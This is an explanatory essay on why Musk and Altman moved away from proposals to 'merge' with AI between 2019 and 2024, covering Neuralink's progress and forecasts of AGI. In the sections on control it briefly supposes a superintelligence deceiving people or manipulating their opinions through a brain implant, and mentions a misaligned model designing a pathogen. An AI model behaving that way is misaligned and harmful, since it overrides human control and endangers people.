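# Why technology leaders talked less about merging with AI as they built it, 2019 to 2024

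## What was merging with AI supposed to solve?

Merging with artificial intelligence, often shortened to "the merge", is the proposal that people should join with AI systems so that humans and machines do not become rivals. This can mean connecting the brain to a computer with an implant, or relying on AI so closely and constantly that person and program work as one. Between 2016 and 2018 its advocates included Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds start-ups. They had co-founded OpenAI, an AI research laboratory, and Musk was also setting up Neuralink, which develops brain implants. By 2023 Altman was running OpenAI, Musk was starting a competitor, and both men usually gave other reasons for expecting AI to turn out well.

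The proposal to merge with AI was a response to worries about machines that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. (OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", as quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.) Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything. Researchers who fear such a system usually look to alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They call the difficulty of controlling a system smarter than its makers the control problem. Merging looked like a way around this problem because, if people were part of the AI, nobody would have to control it from outside.

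### OpenAI came before the implants

The dates rule out the explanation that two men believed in merging with AI, lost faith in the idea and turned to building AI instead.

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023), traces Musk's fear of AI to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind. The next year, at his birthday party, Musk argued with Larry Page of Google, who thought machines that surpassed people would be the next stage of evolution. In January 2014 Google announced that it was buying DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that became public largely through Musk's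 later lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment".

That laboratory was announced on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) wrote in the announcement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it. Musk had sent Altman a draft with nearly the same phrase three days earlier. The announcement did not mention brain implants. Musk later took the phrase more literally, and Isaacson writes that one reason for Neuralink was the wish to tie AI systems to the wills of individuals.

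Neuralink registered in California as a "medical research" company in July 2016, seven months after OpenAI's launch, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017). Musk confirmed that it existed the following March. Altman published his essay on merger in December 2017, when OpenAI was two years old. People already building AI thus saw merger as a way their work could end well.

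Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. At the time, OpenAI (2018) cited a potential conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI. In a timeline that OpenAI published years later, during its legal fight with Musk, his departure follows a failed bid for control of the laboratory. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023.

### What Musk and Altman proposed

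Musk made his first widely reported case for merging with AI at the Code Conference in California in June 2016, before Neuralink existed. He described a "neural lace", a mesh of very fine wires that would settle among the cells of the brain. It would be a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read signals from the brain or write signals to it. Musk called the result a "third, digital layer" of the mind, the South China Morning Post reported, and he hoped surgeons could insert the lace through a vein in the neck without opening the skull. The purpose was to raise bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between a person and a machine each second. People take in a great deal through their eyes and ears but put out very little, since they can only talk and type so fast. "We're I/O bound – particularly output bound," Digital Trends quoted him as saying. He also said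 that somebody had to build the lace, and BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots* reports that he said he probably should if nobody else did.

Three months later the two men discussed the idea on camera in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). Altman asked what a good future with AI looked like. Musk replied that AI technology should be widely available, which he said was why they had founded OpenAI, and that someone had to solve the high-bandwidth link to the brain. He said people already had a digital extension of themselves in their phones and computers, and a fast enough link to it would make each person an "AI human symbiote". He called this outcome the best of the alternatives he could think of, but said he was not advocating it.

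Altman gave his own reason for merging with AI in Tad Friend's October 2016 profile of him in *The New Yorker*. "Any version without a merge will have conflict," he told Friend, with either people enslaving the AI or the AI enslaving them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the passage. The most extreme merger Altman could imagine was people uploading their brains to the cloud, which he said he would love.

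Altman developed the idea in *The Merge*, a short essay from the end of 2017. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075, but argued that it had already begun, because phones told people what to do, social media feeds set their moods, and search engines shaped what they thought. He wrote that people could merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If they managed neither, he expected humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He ended with a request that commentators seldom repeat, asking the whole world to start taking the matter more seriously immediately, because the merge would need worldwide coordination, which is slow to arrange. He did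 not say exactly what governments or companies should coordinate on, but he evidently did not think that a good merge would come about by people buying devices one at a time.

The friendship option stretched the meaning of "merging" far. In a reply dated 7 December 2017, the blogger Hudson objected that using technology, or deferring to it, is not merging with it. If tool use counted, he wrote, crows had begun to merge too. This is a good objection to most of Altman's examples, but it is weaker against a companion that people confide in daily, which was still mostly hypothetical in 2017.

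Musk returned to the theme in a November 2018 television interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises. He said that humans must merge with machines to survive AI, and guessed that an implant able to do this was about a decade away. He made the same argument at Neuralink's public presentation in 2019.

All these statements assume that superhuman AI is coming whether or not anyone approves. Altman wrote that scientific progress of this kind "probably cannot be stopped". In 2015 Musk told Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, that "we shouldn't build it". Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)* recounts that by 2017 Musk had decided his warnings were having no effect and that he had better help to develop AI well. Anyone who accepts that superhuman AI is coming doesn't need to find merging with it attractive, only better than what would happen otherwise.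 Musk and Altman gave four answers to how it would be better, often together, and the four rest on different premises.

### Rivalry

Altman's main argument is based on treating AI as a species. He assumes that a superhuman AI will have its own desires, including to become the dominant species "on the planet and beyond", and that humans want the same thing. Because only one species can be dominant, he concludes that they will fight. His remedy is for humans and AI to form one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. Talk of species was common in Altman's circle. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early OpenAI donor, told him in an interview published by Y Combinator (2016) that people would very probably create "another cognitive species" within 50 to 100 years, though Hoffman thought it might as easily be a new kind of human as a machine.

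Altman's essay assumes that an AI would want to dominate, a doubtful premise for which it offers no argument. Musk's version doesn't need that premise. He told Axios that *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into small corners of the Earth. This didn't require humans to hate gorillas. A large enough gap in ability is sufficient, provided that both sides need some of the same land or resources.

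On Altman's own account, merging does not require an implant, since friendship with a chatbot would count. But friends are still two parties, and a friendship prevents conflict only if the chatbot already cares what happens to people. Giving it that concern is alignment, the problem that merger was meant to get around. Electrodes would not obviously turn two parties into one either. Uploading would come closest, and Truthdig concludes that Altman must mean uploading, because AI cannot become biological and so humans have to become digital. That is a fair inference from the talk of two species, though "The Merge" never mentions uploading and the *New Yorker* quotation presents it as the extreme case.

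### Control

Musk put more weight on another argument, that an AI cannot go its own way if it is part of a person. The argument assumes that a separate and vastly more intelligent AI may pursue goals contrary to human interests, that an AI closely joined to a human mind will not, and that bandwidth determines how closely the two are joined. He told Urban that if people could communicate only as fast as two thumbs type on a phone, the AI would find them too slow to talk to and would "go by itself". He thought the AI was likelier to turn on people the more it remained "other".

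Musk based the idea on how the brain already works. The limbic system, an older set of structures, supplies instincts and emotions, while the cortex does the reasoning. The two sometimes disagree but mostly work well together, and Musk told Altman he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. AI would be a third layer, as much a part of the person as the other two, and people would experience its ideas as their own. He said in the same interview that if everyone who wanted such a link could have one, nobody would need to fear a tyrannical AI, "because we are the AI, collectively".

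This argument requires an implant more clearly than any other, and the implant must write to the brain as well as read from it. OpenAI's founding statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" expressed the same aim without calling for an implant, but a program that follows a person's instructions is still separate from that person.

Urban objected that even with an implant, a computer would think enormously faster than a brain. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but said it was "directionally correct". More bandwidth may help with the difference in speed, but it does not determine whose aims would prevail, because two systems can exchange a great deal of information while one deceives the other. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in a single body and depend on it to survive. Engineers train an AI separately, and a faster connection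 would not give it the same stake in that body's survival. The connection would also carry signals in both directions. Urban warned that a hacker could use an implant to change someone's opinions without the victim noticing, and a superintelligence with goals of its own would presumably be better at this than any hacker.

In Altman's account, too, people were losing control as they became more closely joined to machines in 2017. As evidence that the merge had begun, he described algorithms that no single person understood any longer and his own addiction to the internet, which he had broken only with real effort.

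### Keeping up

Musk thought that people would have a problem even if AI turned out to be kind. "If you assume any rate of advancement in AI, we'll be left behind," he said at the Code Conference, according to Ricker's *Elon Musk* in The Verge. He expected people to be so far below the AI in intelligence that they would live like house cats, which he told Urban was a good outcome. At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, he separated this worry from the previous one and said that a fast interface might solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017).

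The argument assumes that the gap in ability will keep growing, that people would mind becoming useless even if they were safe and comfortable, and that their slow connection to computers is what holds them back. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, Musk said in Dubai that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10, a ratio of a hundred billion to one. If the connection is the bottleneck, an implant is indispensable, because improving the phone won't make people's thumbs any faster. Musk told Urban he had ruled out genetics as another way of enhancing people because a human being needs twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". He expected people without disabilities to be able to use brain implants in eight to ten years.

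Whether the connection is the bottleneck is much less clear than the numbers make it look. A person with a very fast link to a superintelligence would get its answers sooner, but would not necessarily have anything to add to them. Musk would reply that this separates person and machine in the wrong place, because once the AI is a layer of the mind, its contribution is the person's contribution. Urban, who was sympathetic and spent weeks on the subject, found that he could grasp this idea only briefly before losing it. The argument depends on the idea, because without it the implant would leave a person better informed but still far less intelligent than the AI.

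### Spreading power

The remaining argument is that advanced AI will give enormous power to whoever has it, and that a single owner might be malicious or might lose the technology to a thief or a foreign intelligence agency. On this view, many AI systems of roughly equal strength, with many different owners, would keep each other in check. Musk used Superman to explain this to Urban, saying that it is fine if everybody comes from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a serious problem. On Axios he gave Neuralink the same purpose, to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence "in a purely digital form".

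Ordinary access to AI would be enough for this, without an implant. The argument was OpenAI's reason for existing before it was Neuralink's. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, used it to answer a magazine's fact-checker, writing that many agents of similar capability "could keep any one bad actor in check". The case for an implant depends on the control argument, because an AI that its users cannot control protects none of them, however evenly it is distributed. An implant would also create a new concentration of power in the company that made the device and maintained its software. Torres similarly asks who would own the computers on which uploaded minds lived and who would be allowed in.

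The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized the argument six days after OpenAI's launch. In Alexander (2015), *Should AI Be Open?*, he complained that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, when the hard part was building one that anybody could use. He also saw that the argument depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, many groups would have AI systems of similar strength, and checks and balances could work. In a fast one, there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls the AIs, and publishing the research would only have helped the least careful developer get there first.

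Musk received a link to Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016 and forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". They had agreed on how much science to share, but had not addressed the larger question of whether control of AI would be shared along with its benefits. People who live well off a superintelligence that somebody else runs might not be treated cruelly, but they are still in much the position that Musk had told his audiences to avoid.

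## Did the talk of merging really fade?

Musk went on talking about merging with AI from 2019 to 2024, mostly at events for the company that was building the implants. Altman stopped arguing for it in his essays, though in 2023 he still talked about mind-reading devices on a podcast. The fade is real, then, but it is mainly a change in what one man published. The main statements of those years were these:

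| Date | Speaker | Occasion | What he said about merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Musk | First public showing of Neuralink's implant | AI will leave people behind even if it is benign; an implant gives them the option of merging |
| November 2019 | Musk | Interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman | People cannot outsmart a digital supercomputer, so they should join it; the chance of success is "above zero percent" |
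| August 2020 | Musk | Neuralink demonstration with pigs | Reducing the threat from AI may be the most important thing the device does |
| March 2021 | Altman | Essay, "Moore's Law for Everything" | Nothing |
| November 2022 | Musk | Neuralink "Show and Tell" | Phones and computers already make everyone a cyborg "in a way" |
| February 2023 | Altman | Essay, "Planning for AGI and beyond" | Nothing |
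| April to June 2023 | Altman | Conversations for a profile in The Atlantic | Nothing; he calls his old fear that AI would leave humans behind "so naive" |
| October 2023 | Altman | Interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan | A device outside the skull will one day read people's thoughts |
| June 2024 | Ray Kurzweil | Book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | People will merge with AI, starting in the 2030s |
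| July 2024 | Musk | Neuralink online update | Closer symbiosis is still the long-term goal, but many years away |
| August 2024 | Musk | Another interview with Fridman | Symbiosis is the "long-term aspiration"; it may help with AI safety but is no panacea |
| September 2024 | Altman | Essay, "The Intelligence Age" | Nothing |

### Musk kept the aim and lost the urgency

Neuralink first showed its implant on 16 July 2019, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. Musk told the audience that the implant would treat serious illnesses and eventually "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", which Axios highlighted as the key quote in *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*. Verdict reported his explanation of the second purpose: even a benign AI would leave people behind, but with a fast enough implant "we can actually go along for the ride".

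The implant was also meant for healthy people. Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* reports that a neurosurgeon on the team said the longer-term aim was an operation safe and easy enough for them to choose. Musk compared it to laser eye surgery. Asked how the company would make money, he said that treating brain disease would pay for itself, then joked that superhuman intelligence could repay the loan.

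By 2019, journalists were asking experts about the proposal to merge with AI, and some agreed with Musk. Ian Pearson, a futurologist, told Verdict that merging was the only safe way to reach AI smarter than people, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Coventry University, had told Wired that he was "100%" with Musk. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea ludicrous. He and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, thought that people would do better to regulate AI or to cultivate the things that machines are bad at.

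Musk's enthusiasm had limits even then. Brown recalls in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain* that Musk told Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma in August 2019 that human speech must sound to a computer like very slow whale song. Three months later, on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Fridman asked him which of three ways of escaping harm from AI was the most promising: more research on AI safety, settling other planets, or merging with AI. Musk ran a company devoted to each of the last two, but he chose neither. He talked instead about the lack of investment in AI safety and the need for a government agency to oversee AI, as other agencies oversee aircraft and medicines. He worried that the agency would come too late, since the car industry had fought seat belts for years after everyone knew they saved lives.

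Musk made the case for merging only when Fridman brought the conversation back to Neuralink. He said people would never be smarter than a digital supercomputer, so "if you cannot beat them, join them". When Fridman asked whether he hoped Neuralink would make this possible, Musk put the chance "above zero percent" and quoted a joke from the film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which a man is delighted to hear that his odds are one in a million. Musk said the odds might improve to one in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink progressed. He said the interface should exist before the singularity, or at least not long after it. By singularity he meant the point at which digital superintelligence makes the future extremely uncertain.

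This interview is evidence against reading Musk's later caution as a retreat. He was already calling merger a long shot in 2019, and when he was free to suggest any remedy, he talked about regulation.

Musk made his strongest statement of the period on 28 August 2020, when Neuralink presented three pigs, one of which, Gertrude, had an implant that picked up nerve activity from her snout. He said the device would be important "from an existential threat standpoint", and that this might be the most important thing it achieved, according to the AFP report in Daily Sabah's *Musk shows off progress on Neuralink brain-computer* (2020). CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People* (2020) quotes him on "AI symbiosis" and a world under "the combined will of the people of Earth". He was now combining the arguments about control and spreading power, whereas the year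 before he had relied on the one about keeping up. The event was also a recruiting drive, which gave Neuralink a reason to describe its work as essential to the future of humanity. That doesn't make Musk insincere, but the setting favored the grandest version of his view.

Neuralink's next big presentation fell on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. A running account by Teslarati (2022), a news site that follows Musk's companies, described monkeys typing with their minds, plans for a first human patient within about six months, a better battery charger, a surgical robot, and hopes of restoring sight to the blind and movement to people with severed spinal cords. It contained almost nothing about merging with AI, apart from a hint from Musk that some of the evening's topics would be esoteric. Bove (2022), in *Elon Musk says he will test out his own brain implant*, reported that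 Musk believed everyone would eventually need an implant to keep up with AI, but described this as something he had said "in the past".

Musk's merger talk did not end that evening, though those two accounts alone could suggest it did. He asked the audience what people would do about a digital superintelligence much smarter than any human, and Engadget's *Neuralink CEO Elon Musk expects human trials within six months* quotes his opening remark that "we are all already cyborgs in a way", which he had been saying since 2016. But the emphasis had shifted toward medical uses. The company was asking the Food and Drug Administration for permission to operate on people, and Neurotech Reports' *BCI Madness* (2022) noted his commitment to put medical uses first in the coming months. Reporters covered the trial because it was news and treated the rest as background that their readers knew.

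The first human patient received a Neuralink implant in January 2024. In an update broadcast that July, transcribed in *Elon Musk Neuralink Update* (2024), Musk introduced the old aim almost apologetically. He said the long-term goal "sounds a little esoteric" but was to reduce the risk that AI poses to civilization through a closer symbiosis of human and digital intelligence, and that it would take many years. He then went back to the patient, who was playing the strategy game *Civilization* by thought alone, and to the surgeons' plans for stopping the implant's threads from slipping out of the brain. Later he returned to symbiosis to explain why the connection's speed mattered, and he said twice that Neuralink wanted to give people "superpowers" as well as restore what they had lost.

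In 2018, Elon Musk told Axios that "the long-term aspiration with Neuralink would be to achieve a symbiosis" with AI. In August 2024, he told Lex Fridman that "the long-term aspiration of Neuralink is to improve the AI human symbiosis" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). His reason had not changed. He said an AI that communicates at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a person who manages a few bits, and that for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".

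Fridman then asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety. Musk called it "an idea that may help" but did not want to claim that it was a panacea or a sure thing. He described his reasoning, the old argument about control, as something he had been thinking about "many years ago". Business Insider's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could help humans compete with AI* (2024) turned this exchange into a claim by Musk that the chips "could be the best way" to stop AI from surpassing humans, which was closer to Fridman's question than to Musk's answer. Press reports thus understated Musk's commitment to merging in 2022 and overstated it in 2024, so transcripts are the better source where they exist.

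Musk did add one idea in 2024. When Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, Musk suggested that they might be its "source of will". He argued that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, the seat of appetite and emotion, yet spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's wishes, and that a benign AI might do the same for people. He had described the brain this way before, but in 2019 he used the comparison to argue that a third, digital layer could live peacefully with the other two, not to find a role for humans. The 2024 suggestion is more hopeful than the evidence allows, since nobody has shown how to tie an AI to a person's wants.

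Musk's timeline had slipped. In November 2018 he guessed that the goal was about a decade away, or roughly 2028. In August 2024 he thought people might become "some sort of futuristic cyborg" in 10 to 15 years, or between 2034 and 2039. Both guesses are loose and they describe slightly different things, but by those guesses the goal was no closer after nearly six years of work. Neuralink would treat patients with damaged nerves first, and would consider healthy customers only after thousands of people had used the implants for years with minimal risk. Musk still agreed with Fridman that hundreds of millions of people would have a Neuralink within a couple of decades.

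Musk's aim stayed the same and his confidence was modest in both 2019 and 2024, but his urgency weakened. In 2019 he said the implant had to arrive before superintelligence or soon after it. In 2024 he described a product for the 2030s without repeating that condition, and by then he was also building AI at xAI.

These statements are an imperfect measure of what Musk believed, because nearly all of them come from Neuralink's own presentations or from interviews about Neuralink, where merging was bound to come up. The presentations were also irregular, with more than two years between the one with pigs and the one with typing monkeys, so a year with few such statements may mean only that the company had nothing to show. A fairer test would be what Musk proposed when someone asked him about the dangers of AI without discussing implants. Fridman's first question in 2019 came close to that test,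 and merging was not Musk's main proposal.

### Altman stopped writing about it

Altman had no implant company to promote in these years, so his case is in some ways easier to interpret. His three main texts on the future of AI were "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), about sharing the wealth that AI would create; "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), about how OpenAI meant to introduce the technology; and "The Intelligence Age" (2024), about the prosperity he expected from AI. None of them proposes that people merge with AI or mentions brain implants.

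Some of these omissions are stronger evidence than others. The 2021 essay is weak evidence because it is about taxing companies and land, a subject in which merging would rarely come up. The 2023 essay is much stronger evidence because in it Altman considers how humanity might get safely through the arrival of superintelligence. In 2016 he had said that any version of that future without a merge would end in conflict, so if he still believed this, he had good reason to say so there. Corporate caution may explain the omission, since he was writing as chief executive on OpenAI's website. It explains less about the other two essays, which he published on his own websites, as he had "The Merge".

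The best evidence about Altman in this period comes from the conversations in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (Andersen, 2023), a profile in The Atlantic. Andersen met him several times, first at OpenAI's offices in April 2023 and then in Seoul and Singapore. Altman told him that as a younger adult he had been afraid, and also very slightly excited, that people would create something that would "far surpass us", go off to colonize the universe and leave humans the solar system. Andersen asked whether he meant as a nature reserve. "Exactly," Altman said. "And that now strikes me as so naive."

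He didn't say which part was naive, so it is unclear whether he was rejecting the worry behind "The Merge", though it sounds that way. He still thought AI could surpass people, and in the same conversations he imagined telling a future system to work out the rest of physics. He also still thought AI was dangerous. He had just signed a public statement that described it as an extinction risk, and he worried about a misaligned model designing a pathogen, although he put the chance of catastrophe nearer to 0.5 percent than to 50.

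Altman probably no longer pictured AI as a rival with its own goals. He insisted to Andersen that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was much more like a tool than a creature. "The Merge" had treated AI as a second species, but people don't need to merge with a tool to keep it from turning on them. However, Altman limited the remark to GPT-4. He also thought it might be prudent to build an AI with real agency soon, so that people could get used to such systems while they were still weak. He may still have expected a later model to become the kind of rival "The Merge" described.

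The profile doesn't mention merging. It does cover almost every worry that merging was meant to address, and Altman and his colleagues had other remedies for each. For an AI with goals of its own, they proposed alignment research and an international watchdog like the one for atomic energy. OpenAI had promised the research a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. To address the concentration of power, Altman suggested giving everyone on Earth an equal annual share of the world's AI computing capacity, to use, sell or pool with others. He called this idea highly speculative and "probably bad".

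Andersen also raised the worry about keeping up, and compared the people of the future to the well-fed human pets in the film *WALL-E*. Musk had used house cats to make the same point. Altman thought the danger that people would atrophy was a red herring. He said people would have their limited "biological compute capacity" free for more interesting things, and anything they figured out with an AI's help would still count as human progress. There is room to doubt that this answer is adequate, as Andersen did, but the exchange is more informative than the essays because the old questions came up and Altman answered without proposing a merge.

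The gentler kind of merger, friendship with a chatbot, was already happening by 2023. Andersen asked Altman about Replika, an app that had run on OpenAI's models and whose users often reported falling in love with their artificial companions. Altman said that he didn't judge people who wanted a relationship with an AI, "but I don't want one". They were talking about romance more than friendship, so his answer doesn't exactly contradict his view that closeness to chatbots would help to save the species. Still, given that view, he might have been expected to show more interest.

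What an interview covers also depends on what the interviewer wants to know. Andersen had clearly read the 2016 *New Yorker* profile of Altman. He quotes it on how slowly AI learned in its early days, and he asked Altman about its most notorious passage, on the stockpile of guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. Altman's warning about conflict is in the same profile. Andersen's article contains no question about that warning, so we can't tell from it whether Altman had changed his mind or would have repeated the warning if asked.

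Altman came closer to the subject of merging on Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2023, when he predicted that a device outside the head would one day read a person's internal monologue (Jeans, 2023, *Sam Altman*). The wearer would think something and see words appear in reply in their field of vision. Altman called this a very valuable tool and thought it inevitable. He said people were "already a little down that path", since anyone without a phone was at a disadvantage. He also expected virtual reality to become so absorbing that some people would seldom want to leave it.

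Much of this could have come from "The Merge", which also took the phone as proof that merging was under way. But in Jeans' account, Altman wanted the device because it would be useful, not because people needed to make peace with another species, and nothing terrible would happen to those who declined to wear it. He seems to have kept his prediction that people and machines would grow closer, but stopped presenting that closeness as a way to protect people.

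### Did the speakers change instead?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has worked at Google for years, kept predicting a merger. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that humans would merge with their technology and that the singularity would come in 2045. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded in 2022, he said that by 2045 people would be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in June 2024 with the subtitle *When We Merge with AI*. He still predicts the singularity for 2045, and he expects the merging to begin in the 2030s, when microscopic robots in the bloodstream connect the brain to computers in the cloud.

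By 2024 Kurzweil had seen the same progress in language models as Altman had, and he took it as support for merging. So the arrival of capable AI did not by itself make the idea untenable, or even too embarrassing for his publisher to put on the cover of his book. Musk and Altman had first recommended merging as the least bad way out of a dangerous situation, a reason that would no longer hold if the danger receded or a better way out appeared. Kurzweil had always seen it as the next step in human evolution and desirable in itself, so events could do much less to undermine his case. He also did not run a frontier lab or have to reassure senators.

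More people joined the public debate during this period, which may partly explain why talk of merging seemed to fade. Suppose four people dominated discussion of AI's future in 2017, and two of them favored merging. If ten people dominated it by 2023, and only the same two favored merging, the share in favor would have fallen from half to a fifth without anyone changing their mind.

Something like this did happen after ChatGPT. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published two of the best-known optimistic essays of the period, in June 2023 and October 2024. Neither man was known for calling for humans to merge with AI, and both based their optimism on other things. OpenAI's researchers also became public figures. Andersen's profile gives Ilya Sutskever, by then the company's chief scientist, almost as much room as Altman to discuss superintelligence.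 Sutskever imagined the AI of the future as an automated organization as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles, and when Andersen asked what would keep it on humanity's side, he talked about alignment. Greg Brockman, the company's president, talked about how much he wanted to use GPT-4. Reporters who once had to ask Musk about the future of AI could now ask any of these people.

Yet some talk of merging also came from the newcomers, if Sutskever counts as one. In October 2023, the month Altman appeared on Rogan's podcast, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that many people might one day choose to become part AI to keep up, and that he might do so himself. His version was milder than Musk's, since he presented merging as a possibility for after the problem of rogue AI had been solved, whereas Musk had hoped that merging would help to solve it.

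A change of speakers also cannot explain Altman's shift, because he was prominent in both periods. He argued for merging in 2016 and 2017, then wrote three essays about the future of AI without mentioning it. Musk kept talking about merging, and Andreessen and Amodei had never argued for it.

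## Were brain implants too slow to keep people level with AI?

A simple explanation for why technology leaders talked less about merging with AI is that AI improved much faster than brain implants, so people lost hope of merging with it in time. This explanation makes two claims, that useful implants would arrive after superintelligence and that even a person with an excellent implant would fall behind. A long pause in AI development would address the first problem by giving surgeons time to catch up, but it would not make an implant any more useful.

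### AGI came closer

In 2017, most guesses for the date of the merger fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman expected it sooner than most people did, because computing power and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially. But in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he says that "nothing was working" in OpenAI's first years. Greg Brockman took up weight lifting in 2017 so that he would have something to show for his time if the company failed.

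The outlook changed with language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released in June 2018, on more than 7,000 books. GPT-2, trained on more than 8 million web pages, could translate between languages although nobody had deliberately trained it on matching pairs of sentences. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and the computing power all grow, a pattern they called "scaling laws". Ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cut the error by about 16 percent as long as text and computing power did not run short. GPT-3 followed that May with 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples typed into the prompt.

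These results shortened timelines, the forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, because progress no longer seemed to depend on a new idea. A company with enough money could buy progress. By 2023, the largest training runs had been doubling in scale about every six months for some years, a rate of roughly a thousandfold in five years.

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the median forecast for AGI moved from around 2050 at the start of 2020 to around 2026 by mid-2023. The exact year deserves little weight, since it depends on how the question defines AGI, and people who enjoy forecasting AI may not be typical judges of it. But a 24-year shift is harder to dismiss. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. By 2025, Altman was writing in *The Gentle Singularity* as though "something close to AGI" had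 already arrived.

### Neuralink fell behind its own schedule

Musk gave his first dates for Neuralink in April 2017, and Toh (2017), in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, reported them. Brown recorded the company's goal for a first patient in 2019, and Vance (2022), in *Musk’s Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients*, a later one. Musk added a target for the number of recipients on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024. The company missed every date that has come due:

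| Date of promise | What Musk or Neuralink promised | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years | 2021 | Nothing on sale by late November 2026 |
| April 2017 | Implants usable by people without disabilities in eight to ten years | 2025 to 2027 | The company now aims for a first healthy recipient by 2030 |
| 2019 | A first human patient | End of 2020 | 28 January 2024 |
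| November 2022 | A first human patient within six months | May 2023 | 28 January 2024 |
| August 2024 | Ten recipients in total | End of 2024 | Twelve by September 2025 |

The first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016. Before the operation he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Now he moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go, which lets him send messages, shop and play chess. The implant picks up signals about the movements he intends, and software turns them into commands for a computer. The AI is not inside his brain, so Vance's profile of Arbaugh in *LIFE* overstates the connection when it presents him as a man with AI "fused right into his brain".

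Musk's argument about control requires a device that also writes to the brain. Neuralink's first such product is Blindsight, which feeds images into the visual cortex of blind people. In May 2026 the company expected Blindsight's first patient by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Giving blind people images of their surroundings is very worthwhile, but it is far from giving them a superintelligence's thoughts.

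Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company put the total at "30+" in late November 2026. The Food and Drug Administration had just let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support a request to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or when the study would end.

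DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, wants an "otherwise healthy person" to have the implant by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2024 condition that thousands of people should first use the device for years with little risk. Between September 2025 and November 2026 the number of recipients grew by about 15 a year, and at that rate the company would need more than 60 years to reach a thousand. Musk has promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery, so the rate should rise. But it would have to rise enormously, and almost at once, for thousands of people to have years of experience by 2030. Implanting a single healthy volunteer by then is more believable, but it would not keep the rest of humanity level with AI.

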